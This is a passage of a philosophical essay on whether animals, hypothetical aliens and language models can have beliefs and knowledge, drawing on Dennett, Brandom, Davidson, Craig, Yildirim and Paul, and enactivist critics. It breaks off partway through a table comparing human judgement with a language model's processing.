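An observer who is free to invent beliefs and desires can explain any behaviour. Bennett gives the example of an animal climbing a tree. It might want warmth and think there is a fire up there, want food and think the treetop is edible, or want a mate and think one is in the tree. To choose between these explanations, Bennett requires the animal's beliefs to depend systematically on what it senses, and its desires to change slowly or for reasons an observer can detect. The same few desires must then explain many actions, and most of the explanations fail that test.

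Even then, it may be hard to say exactly what an animal believes. Some philosophers object to saying that a dog believes a squirrel ran up a tree, because people's idea of a squirrel includes things that mean nothing to a dog, such as being related to rats. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, replies that researchers could test which things dogs can tell apart and then describe the dog's belief at greater length, leaving out what applies only to people. Like Kornblith, he thinks such work can begin without a definition of its subject, in this case what it is for a mental state to be about something.

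McCarthy expected few rival descriptions to survive. He compared ascribing beliefs to solving a coded message. Nobody can prove that a solution is the only one, but people almost never find two unless the message is very short. A thermostat is like a very short message, and McCarthy gave a second description of it, with one belief about the actual temperature and another about what it should be. He could not say which description was better.

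Dennett thinks that real ambiguity is possible even for people. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who ascribe somewhat different beliefs to a woman called Ella. Both predict her well over the years, and each treats his own failures as noise. They may still disagree about a momentous decision, and the one who gets it right may be wrong about something else the next day. Dennett holds that there need be no further fact about which beliefs Ella really has. (Quine and Davidson had raised a related problem about translating what other people say.)

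If this is right, whether Ella knows something will sometimes have no answer, because she has the necessary belief on Brown's description but not on Jones's. McCarthy suggested saying that a system believes something when all reasonably good descriptions of it agree that it does. On this rule, Ella clearly knows her own address, since no description without that belief could explain how she gets home every day. The same is true of most everyday knowledge. Rival descriptions are a greater problem for very simple systems, whose behaviour fits too many descriptions.

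### Systems that behave alike but work differently

The philosopher L. A. Paul, who has her own account of what a knower must be, objects that an observer using the intentional stance cannot distinguish systems that behave alike but work differently. For example, one program might multiply numbers while another looks up the answers in a table. If their answers are the same, an observer who relies on the stance has no reason to describe them differently.

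Dennett replies that ignoring such differences can be reasonable. He made a second set of striped pictures by a different process, gradually sharpening blurred bands, and the results looked much like the first set. He argues that even someone with good evidence about which process made a picture can sensibly use the same simple description for both sets. This is a fair defence of the stance as a method of prediction. But people who ask whether a machine knows something often also want to know whether to rely on it in new conditions, and that may depend on how it works.

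The complaint does not apply to every version of the view. McCarthy preferred to define beliefs by a system's internal states, because beliefs do not always show in behaviour. For example, a person may think you stupid but be too polite to say so. He added that trying to understand a computer by defining each of its qualities through behaviour would get nowhere unless one supposed that it had a memory and other hidden parts. Halpern and Moses's definition also depends on internal states. Under their definition, if one of two otherwise identical machines records when each message arrived but never uses the record, it knows something that the other does not.

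A defender of the stance can also consider what a system would do in other circumstances. Russell's man with the stopped clock will catch his train, just like someone who looks at a working clock. An observer can tell them apart by asking what each would have done ten minutes earlier. Giving the two programs numbers too large for the table separates them in the same way.

But suppose nobody could ever give the programs such numbers. The defender can then say that both know that 17 × 23 is 391, but only one knows how to multiply. People say much the same of two pupils when one has memorised the answers and the other works them out. This reply limits Paul's complaint to skill and understanding, unless knowing a fact also requires some understanding. Ryle thought it did, and denied that a man who could only recite the distance to Henley still knew it.

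## Knowledge as a standing among people who give reasons and inform one another

Some philosophers go further than Ryle and hold that a creature that can't use a claim in reasoning doesn't even believe it. They start from a remark by Wilfrid Sellars in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He wrote that when we call a state knowledge, we are placing it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, and not describing it as a scientist would. In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, McDowell (2018) explains this as a kind of entitlement. A woman who knows that it is raining is entitled to say so, even if she never does.

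Sellars also thought that nobody could fully analyse facts about knowledge into facts of other kinds. If he was right, Flint's search for a purely physical definition was bound to fail. McDowell supports Sellars with a point about explanation from Donald Davidson. Physicists explain an event by showing that it follows a law, whereas people explain each other's beliefs and actions by showing that they make sense given what else the person believes and wants. It would be surprising if anyone could define the terms people use in these explanations using only the terms physicists use in theirs. This argument is about definitions, so it leaves open whether a machine or an alien could have beliefs that make sense in this way.

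### What a person adds to a parrot

Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, asks how a person who reports that something is red differs from a parrot that squawks "that's red" in exactly the same circumstances. The parrot is as reliable as the person, so reliability cannot be the difference. A thermometer can also match a person at detecting when the temperature drops below 70 degrees. Even a lump of iron responds to its surroundings, rusting in some and not in others.

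In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom answers that the person understands what she is saying. She treats "red" as following from "scarlet", as implying "coloured" and as ruling out "green". She can tell what would be evidence for or against her claim. She also commits herself by making it, so other people may ask for her reasons or use her claim as a reason for something else. The parrot does none of this. We can learn from its squawk that something red is nearby, but the squawk means nothing to the parrot.

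Sellars told a story about a tie seller called John, who calls ties green or blue on sight and is usually right. After the shop gets electric lights, he often calls a tie green and then finds in daylight that it is blue. He learns to say "it looks green" when the lights are on. Brandom reads this remark as John withholding commitment, not reporting an inner appearance. John still feels inclined to call the tie green, but he holds back because he knows that he is unreliable under those lights. A parrot that had only learned to respond to colours could not hold back for that reason.

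So Brandom denies that the parrot has knowledge because he thinks it has no belief, not because its belief lacks justification. This lets him accept much of what externalists say. He can agree that chicken-sexers know which chicks are male, because on his view someone who can reason with a concept may know a particular fact without being able to give reasons for it. He denies only that a creature with no grasp of reasons could know anything.

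It is hard to say how much reasoning is enough. A trainer could teach the parrot to say "coloured" after "red", and it would still seem to be only making noises. In Brandom's own example, a typical twenty-month-old who says "The house is on fire" is not claiming that it is, because he does not know what follows from the sentence or what would be evidence for it. His seven-year-old sister knows that the family should get out and that smoke in the kitchen is evidence of a fire. But children get from one stage to the other gradually, so there is probably no first day on which a child believes something.

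### Davidson's argument that belief requires language

Davidson reached a similar conclusion about animals with a different argument. He discussed a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so Davidson asked whether the dog thinks it went up the oldest tree in sight. These would be two different beliefs for a person, but he could make no sense of the question for a dog. He also thought that nobody can have a belief about a tree without many other beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn.

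Davidson conceded that this shows only that there cannot be much thought without language. His main argument has three steps:

1. A creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise, like a man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty.
2. To be surprised, and not just startled, it must realise that what it believed was false. It therefore needs the concept of a belief, as something that can be wrong.
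3. It can get this concept only through language. To understand someone who disagrees with her, a speaker has to think of one world that they are both talking about.

Davidson admitted that he could not prove the third step and offered an analogy instead. A man bolted to one spot can see in which direction an object lies but cannot work out how far away it is, because that takes a second viewpoint. Davidson thought a creature similarly needs someone else's view of an object to distinguish how the object is from how the creature takes it to be.

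The second step is also open to doubt. A dog that digs for a bone and finds nothing may go and dig elsewhere. It seems to have replaced one belief with another, and it could do so without thinking that the first was false. Kornblith's point that young children reason correctly with "or" before they have any notion of truth-values counts against this step too.

Davidson knew that people successfully predict what dogs and frogs will do by crediting them with beliefs. But he argued that an ignorant observer might have no better way to explain a heat-seeking missile's movements than to say that it wants to destroy an aeroplane, and would still be wrong. The missile moves as it does because its builders had that desire. He was right to warn against inferring belief from useful predictions alone, but a dog behaves in far more varied ways than a missile, and nobody built it to carry out a plan.

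Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, offer a less demanding account. They take a belief to be information that a creature can combine with other information and with different desires, so that no single response follows from it. A person who believes that the sun is shining may go to the beach to get a tan or stay at home to protect his skin. An ant that smells oleic acid on a dead nestmate simply carries the body out of the nest, so Starzak and Newen do not credit it with a belief that the nestmate is dead. On this account, having beliefs is a matter of degree. An observer can also have good reason to say that an animal has beliefs without being able to say exactly what they are. This helps answer the philosopher Stephen Stich, who argued that people cannot put an animal's beliefs into words because they share too little of its outlook.

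This account gives a reason to doubt that the piping plover has knowledge. Starzak and Newen point out that when its nest is near, the bird has only one response to a predator, the broken-wing display. It can adjust the display, but it uses information about the predator for only one purpose. The desert ant arguably does better by this standard than one might expect, since it uses path integration for two purposes.

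### Whether infants and animals know things without reasons

McDowell thinks that an animal fleeing a predator does more than react as a thermometer does. The danger makes running away sensible, and he allows that the animal is in some way justified in taking itself to be in danger. But he holds that it does not respond to the danger *as* a reason, because it can't step back and ask whether it ought to run. Brandom draws a sharper line, saying that animals have at most "belief*" and "knowledge*", with asterisks to mark states that only resemble ours. He is happy to let reliabilists describe those states.

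After this concession, Brandom and Kornblith still disagree about people, as well as about who gets to use the word without the asterisk. Kornblith thinks that humans and plovers have the same kind of knowledge and reach it in different ways, while Brandom thinks that even a person's simplest report of a colour differs in kind from anything a parrot does. Kornblith also holds that a knower need not take part in any community's practices, and that those practices should be judged by their reliability. Brandom accepts something close to this standard, since he says that every successful criticism of a way of justifying beliefs shows that it is unlikely to lead to the truth. But then giving reasons looks like one way of getting reliable beliefs, and it is unclear why a creature that gets them in another way should not count as knowing.

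Brandom therefore has to rely on his claim that belief itself requires reasons, and infants make this hard to accept. The twenty-month-old may not understand "The house is on fire", but when he wants milk he goes to the fridge. Sellars accepted that such a child is not yet aware of any facts, because he thought all awareness of facts depends on language. This makes it hard to explain how the child learns to talk, since he seems to learn the word "milk" partly by noticing that there is milk in front of him.

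Michael Williams defends a more moderate view in *What's So Special About Human Knowledge?* (2015). He distinguishes "mature" human knowledge from animal knowledge and describes the mature kind as a kind of authority. People who have this authority are accountable for what they say, and they can lose it by being unreliable, even through no fault of their own. Kornblith objects that requiring knowers to reflect on their beliefs leads to a vicious regress, presumably because each reflection would also need checking. Williams replies that knowers don't have to monitor themselves constantly. They can keep a belief until someone has an appropriate question about it, and they only need to be able to recognise such questions and respond. This view is easier to defend than Brandom's because it need not deny that toddlers know where the milk is.

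### Craig and the search for good informants

Edward Craig (1990) began *Knowledge and the State of Nature* from a different question, namely what people need the concept of knowledge for. Political philosophers have tried to explain government by imagining life without it, and Craig similarly imagined a community that had no concept of knowledge. As Kusch and McKenna (2018) describe it in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, this is a small group of people who talk face to face, cooperate, have different skills and depend on each other for information. Someone who needs to find out whether a tiger is coming cannot always look for himself, so he has to pick out people who are worth asking. Craig's hypothesis is that the concept of knowledge has its roots in a label for good informants. In a typical case, a good informant on some question

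1. is as likely to be right as the inquirer's present needs require,
2. is honest,
3. can get the inquirer to believe the answer,
4. is within reach here and now,
5. is understandable to the inquirer, and
6. has some feature by which the inquirer can recognise a good informant.

If the question is whether a tiger is coming, the recognisable feature might be that the person is at the top of a tree. Craig did not mean the list as a definition, and he thought people would still find the label useful when some of the features were missing.

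Craig calls this early concept protoknowledge. It depends on what one inquirer needs at the moment, applies only to other people, and includes those who are right by luck. Several changes turn it into our concept of knowledge. People start to ask whether they themselves are good informants. They recommend informants to others with different needs, so an informant has to satisfy more demanding inquirers. They begin to accept a recommendation in place of a visible sign like the treetop. And when they act as a group, they care only that someone in the group has the information. The result is the idea of an informant good enough for anyone, whatever their circumstances. A very demanding inquirer would not accept someone who was right by accident, which explains why Gettier's Smith does not count as knowing.

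Craig argued that reliabilism, internalism and several other theories each describe part of what inquirers look for, and go wrong only when their defenders treat that part as the whole. But he already knew these theories when he devised his story, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be. Miranda Fricker, who has built on Craig's work, warned that philosophers can make such stories support any conclusion they like. Kusch and McKenna reply that the story is a simplified model, like those scientists use, and suggest that psychologists could test whether children's understanding of knowledge develops in a similar order. Craig thought that people still need good informants every day, and did not claim to be describing a period of history.

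People also talk about knowledge when nobody needs an informant. Mikkel Gerken gives the example of someone discussing Galileo's life who remarks that Galileo knew in 1616 that the Earth orbits the Sun. Kusch and McKenna answer that the speaker is describing Galileo as a good informant for an earlier or imagined audience. They also grant that the concept of knowledge probably has more than one purpose.

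### Whether knowledge was there before the concept

Kornblith thinks that Craig has described a human practice and not knowledge itself. He compares knowledge with gold, which has a social role that its natural properties, such as its rarity, largely explain. He also says that animals know things without ever pointing out good informants. Craig had anticipated the comparison with natural substances. "Knowledge is not a given phenomenon", he wrote, but something that people mark out with a concept they created to meet certain needs.

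This need not mean that people invented what the concept describes. Dandelions grew long before gardeners classed them with nettles as weeds. In the same way, the man in the tree could see the tiger before anyone had a label for people like him. Craig can agree that a plover has reliable true beliefs while denying that such beliefs already formed a natural category. *Knowledge and Certainties in the Epistemic State of Nature* (2012), which defends and revises his account, calls his project "social cognitive ecology". That brings it closer to Kornblith's idea of knowledge as a fit between an organism and its surroundings, except that here the surroundings include other people.

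Kusch and McKenna also point out that Boyd, whose theory of natural kinds Kornblith adopted, thought that human interests partly define natural kinds. This supports Kusch's objection about the sociology of science, but what a community collectively accepts can be false, and then nobody knows it. Kusch and McKenna's better reply is that even if knowledge is a natural kind, we can still ask how people came to pick it out and what they use the concept for. Kornblith and Craig would then be answering different questions, although they would still disagree about how much weight to give ordinary judgements about who knows what.

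### Which aliens would need the concept

Craig wrote about human communities, but his account also suggests which aliens would need a concept of knowledge. If they lived as separate individuals, found out different things, told each other about them, and were sometimes mistaken or dishonest, they would have to distinguish good informants from bad ones. If they also recommended informants to strangers, their concept should come to resemble ours, whatever their bodies and senses were like. Bernard Williams objected that Craig took cooperation for granted. Aliens who competed with each other would have fewer willing informants, but more reason to care which informants were honest.

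A solitary mind, such as a single organism that covered a planet, would have nobody to ask, but it would still need to decide which of its senses to trust and when to stop investigating. Some philosophers think that the main purpose of saying that someone knows is to signal that an inquiry is over, so even a solitary mind might seem to need the concept of knowledge. But it could stop investigating without the concept. Kusch and McKenna point out that someone who recommends an informant has an audience, whereas there is no obvious need for a general term for stopping.

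Minds that shared all their memories directly might not need the concept either, since none would have information the others lacked. If the sharing was slow or introduced errors, they would have to separate good information from bad, though they might label memories instead of individuals.

Dependence on informants may not be enough to produce the concept of knowledge. Michael Williams argues that the people in Craig's imagined community could get the information they need without any explicit vocabulary for knowledge. A bird can flee at another bird's alarm call without classifying the caller. It is therefore safer to infer that aliens have the concept if they recommend informants to each other, because they need some way to say whom to ask.

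All this concerns who would have the concept of knowledge. A solitary mind could lack it and still know a great deal about its planet's weather, at least on Kornblith's account. Brandom would apparently have to deny this, since he holds that commitments exist only where creatures treat one another as committed. Davidson discussed a similar case from Donald Weiss. Arthur, a dog-like creature from another planet, hatches alone on Earth and has no language. One day he fails to hammer a piece of metal into shape. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson conceded that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs. It is very natural to describe Arthur as surprised, so the case is awkward for anyone who thinks only speakers have beliefs.

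### Machines that give reasons and answer questions

People now ask machines many of the questions they used to ask each other. The Google paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the way everyone depends on experts such as scientists and journalists. It notes that scholars disagree about whether AI systems have justified beliefs, and it sets that question aside. It calls a system an epistemic agent if the system pursues goals such as acquiring information without sustained human input and actively shapes the information environment around it. This definition is sensible for studying risks, but a system could meet it without knowing anything.

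On Brandom's account, a chatbot that can explain what follows from "that's red", and what would count against it, has a clear advantage over the parrot. He describes understanding as practical mastery of such connections, and the seven-year-old had to learn them too, so he cannot dismiss the chatbot's mastery merely because it came from training. He also cannot dismiss the chatbot for lacking feelings, because he says the difference between a sentient animal and an artefact that merely responds is not essential to Sellars's argument.

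However, Sellars's account of observation also requires reliable responses to the world. Brandom says that moves from words to words are empty in a language without moves from the world to words. A system that handled only text would make no observations of its own, though it would use words that people apply to what they see. A blind person also relies on what others see when she learns from them that ripe tomatoes are red, but she observes many other things for herself.

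A machine may have more trouble with commitment. According to Brandom (2018), a speaker who makes a claim takes responsibility for it, and others can always ask what entitles her to it. He thinks people create such commitments by treating one another as committed, so a machine's standing would depend partly on how people treated it. But a speaker must also keep track of what she has said and withdraw what she cannot defend. A machine that kept no record of its conversations could not later answer for what it had said. Its developer might answer for it, as a publisher does for an encyclopaedia, but then the commitment would be the developer's. Michael Williams's idea of authority fits machines more easily in one respect, because people can withdraw authority from an unreliable machine by no longer believing it, even if the errors were not its fault.

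Craig's list gives a different result. People can reach and understand a chatbot, and many users believe what it tells them. They find it harder to recognise when it is a good informant, especially if it sounds equally confident when it is wrong. Marchal and colleagues propose that AI agents should have to demonstrate their competence, that people should be able to test what they say, and that technical systems should record where information came from. In Craig's terms, these measures would give inquirers a recognisable sign like the treetop. The proposals suggest that people need to identify good informants among machines as well as among each other.

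Honesty raises a further problem. Craig distinguished between informants, who tell people things, and mere sources of information, which people can use to work things out. A thermometer is a source, and so is a man whose wet coat shows that it is raining. If a chatbot does not intend to tell anyone anything, as some scholars say, it is a source too, however many reasons it gives. But Craig did not treat honesty as a strict requirement, so people might reasonably call a machine an informant if it otherwise worked like one.

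Even then, the machine might have only protoknowledge. Someone doing a quiz for fun may be content with a chatbot that is right nineteen times out of twenty. A doctor choosing a dose would want a more reliable one, and she would also want to be sure that it had not got the right figure by luck. On Craig's account, our concept of knowledge developed to satisfy inquirers like her.

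## Whether a knower must be a living agent

Craig's criteria for a good informant don't include having a body or biological needs, so a machine might meet them. But some philosophers think that only a living thing that acts for itself can know anything, and that a chatbot is no more a knower than a street map is. The most direct dispute about this took place in 2024 in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, where two researchers credited language models with a kind of knowledge and three others denied that they have any.

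### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul began the exchange. The preprint of their article, *From task structures to world models* (2023), describes ordinary human knowledge as "worldly". Such knowledge depends on a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of part of the world and lets its owner predict and plan. For example, most people know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball. They may never have read this, but they can picture both arrangements and see how each would move. On Yildirim and Paul's definition, a person has worldly knowledge of something only if she uses her world model to grasp it.

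Yildirim and Paul credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which is knowledge of truths that a system has because of its abilities. To predict the next word well, a model has to recognize what sort of task a text sets. If a long passage is followed by "TL;DR" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read"), a summary usually comes next. Yildirim and Paul suggest that a trained model infers the task from the context and predicts accordingly, which takes more than the rules and word patterns of a language. On their account, a model has instrumental knowledge about a ball and a box, for example, if it can answer correctly when asked and has a wide range of other abilities of this sort.

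When Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 about the ball and the box ten times, it was right every time. When they changed "ball" to "sphere" and "box" to "cube", it was wrong eight times out of ten. The new words would be unlikely to confuse someone who pictured the objects. Yildirim and Paul thought GPT-4 might have been comparing how plausible the phrases were, based on how often such words occur together. GPT-4 is long out of date, so this result doesn't show what current models can do. But it illustrates how a system can give a correct answer for reasons that have little to do with how objects move.

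Yildirim and Paul also thought that instrumental knowledge might come to include some worldly knowledge. A language model is too small to store all its training text, so it has to compress the text. One efficient way to compress many descriptions of falling objects would be to represent how objects fall. But there are many other ways to compress text, and Yildirim and Paul conceded that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that models do it this way. Their best evidence was a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position on the board from the network's internal activity.

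On this view, worldly knowledge comes in degrees, for people as well as machines. A rough mental simulation is enough to predict whether spilt water will run left or right, but predicting its exact path requires a detailed one. Detailed world models take a lot of resources to build, so a system may include only as much detail as its usual tasks justify. Yildirim and Paul expected language models to have mostly instrumental knowledge, with a limited worldly part.

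### The map that does not know the way home

The philosophers Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reply that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. It takes knowledge to make and use such things, but the things themselves have none, because they are tools. The map has nowhere to go, and the abacus has no debts to pay. Goddu and colleagues put language models in the same class. Taking up Yildirim and Paul's phrase, they say that crediting these models with knowledge requires three leaps of faith:

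- **From model to thing modelled.** ChatGPT seems to write a first draft because engineers designed it to seem like someone writing. However good the imitation, a model does not turn into what it models.
- **From patterns to causes.** A process that detects statistical patterns and strings words together would have to yield causal knowledge. Its output may match the truths of physics, but that is no reason to say that it knows physics.
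- **From tool to agent.** Language models have no tasks of their own and only perform ours. Strictly, Goddu and colleagues say, they do nothing at all, so they cannot know anything either.

Models generally do not become what they model. A simulated storm, for example, gets nothing wet. But a simulated addition produces a real sum, and knowing might be more like adding than like raining. Goddu and colleagues would reject this comparison, since they say that people calculate with an abacus but the abacus itself does not calculate. Their reason is that the abacus is a tool, so the point about models depends on the point about tools.

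Being a tool does not rule out knowledge either. People breed and train guide dogs for human purposes, and a guide dog knows the way home. One could reply that the dog also has purposes of its own, such as getting its dinner. If so, the map is disqualified because it lacks purposes, not because it is useful to us. The argument therefore depends on the claim that language models are not agents.

Yildirim and Paul answered later that year in a letter headed "Response to Goddu et al.: new ways of characterizing and acquiring knowledge". The heading indicates where they differ from their critics, who think the existing idea of knowledge is adequate and excludes machines. Some of the dispute is about the word "instrumental", which psychologists already use for what animals learn about the results of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Goddu and colleagues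 complain that a system trained only to predict has nothing of this kind. They are right about the usage, but Yildirim and Paul had defined their own term and did not say that language models learn as rats do. Yildirim and Paul had also accepted that instrumental knowledge must include some content about the world before it counts as knowledge in the ordinary sense. Both sides therefore agree that fluent answers alone are not enough for ordinary knowledge, but they disagree about whether a machine could ever have what is missing.

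### What a watcher can learn about causes

Goddu and colleagues argue that prediction, however many observations it draws on, can never give anyone a grasp of what it is to make something happen. Suppose you see lights on a wall go green, yellow, red, and then repeat the sequence. You can predict that green comes next, but you may have no idea that a traffic light outside the window is producing the colours, or what would make them stop.

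There is a mathematical result behind part of this. Take a simpler case, in which a lamp is red half of the time and green the other half, and a patch on the wall always matches it. To an observer the relation looks the same in both directions:

P(patch red | lamp red) = P(lamp red | patch red) = 1.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work Goddu and colleagues cite, writes "do" for a value that someone has set from outside. If you put a red filter on the lamp, the patch turns red, but if you paint the patch red, the lamp carries on as before:

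P(patch red | do(lamp red)) = 1, but P(lamp red | do(patch red)) = ½.

No number of observations of the matching colours would reveal this difference. You have to intervene, or learn from someone who has.

With more than two variables, however, observation can reveal something about causes. Suppose rain and a garden sprinkler each make the lawn wet and are otherwise unconnected. Across all days, knowing whether the sprinkler ran doesn't help you predict whether it rained. But on days when the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely. If the wet lawn caused both the rain and the sprinkling, the pattern would be different, so an observer can rule out that structure without intervening, provided the pattern is not a coincidence. Astronomers likewise know that the Moon causes solar eclipses, although nobody has tested this by moving the Moon.

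Much of a language model's training text, such as repair manuals and laboratory reports, records people's interventions and what happened next, which is another way it differs from lights on a wall. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it from such reports, without running a trial themselves. Goddu and colleagues themselves say that children get their idea of a cause from watching other people's actions as well as from acting. They can answer that a reader must already have some idea of making things happen to understand the reports, and that this idea has to come from a life of action. Humans may well get it that way, but evidence about child development cannot show that there is no other way to get it.

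Even if the argument worked, it would cover only knowledge of causes. The person watching the wall knows that green follows red, although she knows nothing about the traffic light. Someone can also know that Turin is in Italy without knowing how it came to be there. The title *LLMs don't know anything* therefore claims much more than the traffic-light case supports.

Inferring what a system can do from the goal of its training is also risky. Natural selection favours only reproduction, but it has produced animals that can find their way across a desert. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments that try to explain away a language model's apparent mind by giving another causal explanation of its behaviour, and finds none of them conclusive. It holds that our everyday practice of attributing mental states gives some reason to credit these models with metaphysically undemanding ones,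 including knowledge and belief. But this practice gives only weak support to any particular attribution, because people attribute mental states so easily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people saw pursuit, conflict and fear in a film of moving triangles and circles. Users also read understanding into ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot.

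### Machines that run experiments

Prediction has only ever been part of a chatbot's training. As Yildirim and Paul noted, developers also use reinforcement learning, in which feedback on a model's own answers changes how it responds. By 2026, language models also routinely worked as agents that pursued a goal over many steps, running programs and reading the results before deciding what to do next. When a coding agent changes one line and finds that a different test now fails, it has done something like putting a filter on the lamp.

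Some of these systems work in laboratories. *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework* (2025) describes language-model agents that translate a researcher's instructions into experimental procedures and code. In the paper, a "knowledge agent" is a system that can learn and can use what it has learned when responding to other agents. The paper rates a language model alone as a weak knowledge agent, because it is hard to get the model to absorb a laboratory's own documents. This is an engineering definition, and meeting it doesn't prove that a system knows things in the ordinary sense. But a system that can change a setting, measure the result and use it to choose the next setting is collecting the kind of evidence that the person watching the wall lacked.

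So the argument from passive prediction does not apply to machines like these. If they learn what follows from their own moves, they even seem to have instrumental knowledge in the psychologists' sense that Goddu and colleagues prefer. Unlike the rat, such an agent may keep what it has found only in the record of the current session and lose it afterwards. That limits how long it knows something, but a person with severe amnesia can still know, for a minute or so, what someone has just told her.

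Goddu and colleagues could reply that the machine is still performing our tasks and so is not really acting. *Actionability and Simulation* (2016) states the underlying view that only living things act, and that people speak only metaphorically when they say mechanisms act. But it adds that this is action "in our sense", which makes the claim partly a definition. Freire and colleagues propose an intermediate category, the "agentic tool", for artificial systems that can pursue goals with some autonomy but get their objectives and limits from the people who design and use them. This label fits a coding agent much better than "tool" does, but it does not settle whether knowing requires a stronger kind of agency. For that, we need some reason to think that being alive matters.

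### Why being alive might matter

Thompson has such a reason. *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which he wrote with Francisco Varela and Eleanor Rosch, introduced the enactive approach to the mind. Enactivists think that minds grow out of the way all living things keep themselves going. A bacterium takes in sugar and uses it to rebuild its membrane and inner machinery, which let it take in more sugar. If the cycle stops, the bacterium falls apart, so sugar is good for it whether or not anyone thinks so.

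A candle flame also keeps itself going in a way, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it. But the flame doesn't respond when the wax runs low, whereas a bacterium changes direction when it meets less and less sugar. Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added a requirement to the theory, that an organism must register how well it is doing and adjust. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's semantic information, the information a system needs to keep existing, comes closest to a mathematical version of this idea.

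A knower gets things right, and nothing can get things right unless it could also get them wrong. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high is faulty only because people wanted it to show the temperature on the usual scale. A bird that mistakes a hawk for a pigeon is wrong without anyone setting a standard, because the bird itself suffers the consequences. Enactivists infer that only living things can be right or wrong without someone else setting the standard, and that only living things can know anything.

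Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann have applied the same thinking to language. According to their critic Stephen Downes, they hold that language depends on embodiment, participation and precariousness. A person who insults a friend, for instance, puts the friendship at risk. Downes objects that he knows of nobody who thinks language models are complete with respect to language or data. His objection does not address precariousness, because a machine with a record of every past conversation would still risk nothing in the next one.

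It is less clear that knowing requires having something to lose. A dying botanist who no longer cares what becomes of her still knows the names of the flowers beside her bed. Enactivists can reply that she is still alive, and that a knower needs a stake in something, though not in every fact she knows. But if the stake can have so little to do with the fact, it is hard to see what it contributes to her knowing it.

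Standards may also come from sources other than survival. A small boy learns to use the word "dog" correctly because adults correct him, and his life rarely depends on it. Training also corrects a language model, by adjusting its internal numbers when its output misses the target. The model did not choose that target, which engineers set, but the boy did not choose English either. An enactivist will answer that the boy wants people to understand him, while a program loses nothing when it fails, and its developers simply alter it. The two sides disagree about whether a standard imposed by others can become a system's own just by shaping what the system does from then on, or whether the standard must also matter to the system.

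Enactivism does not obviously require a knower to be biological. A robot that had to find its own fuel and make its own spare parts, and that broke down for good if it failed, would have a much better claim to knowledge than a language model, even though it contained no cells. So would an alien made of metal. Today's language models are nowhere near this, because data centre staff supply their power and repair their hardware, and a program does not lose power because it answers badly.

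### Flexibility, from a roundworm to a language model

Paul's taxonomy of knowers, by contrast, runs from *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, to language models, but leaves out thermostats, plants and the sphex wasp. In an article in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026, she describes knowing something as possessing information and being able to use it to guide action. She still requires truth, belief and reliability, but the belief need only be what she calls instrumental belief. She now describes instrumental knowledge as the reliable, successful use of an instrument, and counts next-word prediction as a possible instrument.

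The roundworm has only 302 nerve cells. Orenstein (2026), in *With navigating nematodes, scientists map out how brains implement behaviors*, reports that researchers recorded the activity of a worm's nervous system while the worm steered away from unpleasant odours. The worm uses information about a smell to guide its movements, but a thermostat also uses information about temperature to control the heating. To count the worm as a knower and exclude the thermostat, Paul needs a further requirement, and the natural candidate is flexibility. The worm can, for example, learn to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made it ill.

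The sphex, a digger wasp, is the standard example of a rigid insect, though it is rigid only some of the time. It drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, and goes in to inspect the burrow before pulling the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a short distance during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre got one wasp to do this about forty times. Writers who retell the story often leave out that he later tried it on another colony, where the wasps stopped re-inspecting after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in.

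Plants are also somewhat flexible. A Venus flytrap closes when something touches its trigger hairs twice within about twenty seconds, so it keeps a brief record of the first touch. It uses that record for only one purpose. A desert ant uses its running total of distance and direction for at least two purposes, and a language model can use the fact that Paris is the capital of France in an indefinite number of answers. This series has no obvious gap where knowledge might begin.

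Flexibility is therefore a matter of degree, but that does not make the line arbitrary. Saying that a woman knows the shop is closed helps to explain why she might go to another shop, wait until the morning or warn a friend. Saying that the first sphex knows its burrow is empty explains only why it now pulls in the cricket, which a description of its routine would explain just as well. The more uses a creature can make of a piece of information, the more the word "knows" explains. This is a reason to draw the line roughly where Paul does, though it gives no definite answer about the flytrap or the ant. Starzak and Newen's account of belief, on which information must combine with different desires, supports a line in a similar place.

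A language model is far more flexible than a roundworm, but for an enactivist only the roundworm could be a knower. I find the enactive theory convincing as an account of why things matter to a worm, but much less convincing as an account of what knowledge requires. When we explain how a person found an open shop, we cite what she knew and how she used it, and seldom need to add that she was keeping herself alive.

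### Comparing a person with a bare machine

Critics can also compare how people and machines reach their judgements. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, divide human judgement into seven stages and set a language model's processing beside them:

| Human judgement | Language model |
|---|---|
| Information from the senses and other people | Text prompt |
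| Making sense of the situation | Splitting text into tokens (words and parts of words) |
| Memory, intuition and learned concepts | Recognising patterns in numerical codes for tokens |
| Emotion, motivation and goals | Statistical inference in the network's layers |
| Reasoning | Combining information from the text |
| Monitoring one's own errors and confidence | Forced confidence and hallucination |
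| Judgement guided by values | Predicting what is probable |

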